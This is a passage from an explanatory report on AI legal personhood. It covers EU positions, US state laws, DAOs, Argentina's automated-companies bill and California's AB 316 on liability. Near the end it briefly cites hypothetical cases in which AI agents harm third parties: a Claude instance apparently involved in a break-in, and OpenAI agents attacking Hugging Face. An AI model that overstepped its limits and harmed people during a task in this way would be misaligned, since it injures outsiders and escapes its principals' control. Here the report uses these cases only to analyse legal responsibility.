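Legislatures have shown little interest in making individual agents into persons. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a long-term legal status for robots, under which the most sophisticated autonomous ones could become "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018. The resolution was not binding, and the Commission never proposed such a status. In October 2020 Parliament took the opposite position, stating in its recommendations on liability that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

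The US states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. The Idaho and Utah laws also deny it to animals and parts of nature, which in Utah's law include plants, bodies of water and the weather.

These laws prevent a court from treating an agent instance as a person. They would probably not stop a company that people own and software manages, because the company would be the legal person. Corporate law is sometimes the greater obstacle. Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be human beings, but Wyoming and Tennessee recognize decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members govern them through software, usually on a blockchain. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib consider these laws a useful precedent, but would not copy the use of a blockchain, which often keeps participants anonymous.

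#### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina has come closest to creating something like an A-corp. On May 29, 2026, its government sent Congress a bill that would allow "automated companies" run by AI agents. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had warned that the idea would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. President Javier Milei's office answered in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026) that a legal framework for such companies seems to be a necessary part of the future. Milei maintains that recognizing them would make them easier to regulate, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*.

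Argentina's bill on AI-run companies relies on people more than the debate suggests. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the bill's most autonomous type of company, modeled on a DAO, needs a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature. When it is formed, the company also needs a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations.

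Supporters of A-corps think the bill requires too little. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) approves of its rule that a company must pay from its own assets for harm its agents cause. But the article says the bill requires little more than a declaration in the company's charter and the word "Automatizada" in its name, without the registry, keys or ownership records that would help a victim find the right company. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that Milei said companies would have to disclose their ultimate owners, so the two accounts conflict on ownership disclosure.

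Milei also cited *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a 2023 US case in which a federal court in California found that a DAO could count as a general partnership, whose members are personally liable for its debts. Milei regards this as a failure of existing law, but it helps victims, because they can seek compensation from a group's members even when the group has no legal form.

*Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, a separate bill in Argentina's lower house, the Cámara de Diputados, combines automated companies with rules on identifying real owners and on human responsibility. The government's bill stalled until a Senate committee resumed debate on August 11 (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). Congress does not appear to have passed it by early December.

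#### California's bar on blaming the AI

California has adopted the human-only view in its clearest form. AB 316, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm the plaintiff alleges.

The law still lets defendants dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or show that someone else was partly at fault. If the defense contractor sued in California, neither the homeowner nor Anthropic could end the case by saying that Claude had acted on its own. The homeowner could still argue that a reasonable person would not expect a faster connection to involve a break-in. Anthropic could still argue that the Claude involved was someone else's, and the contractor would need thin identity to rebut that argument.

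AB 316 would matter more if Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California. Without the law, OpenAI's most natural defense might have been that nobody at the company directed the agents at Hugging Face. Instead, it would have to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack, which the warning signs in May would make difficult.
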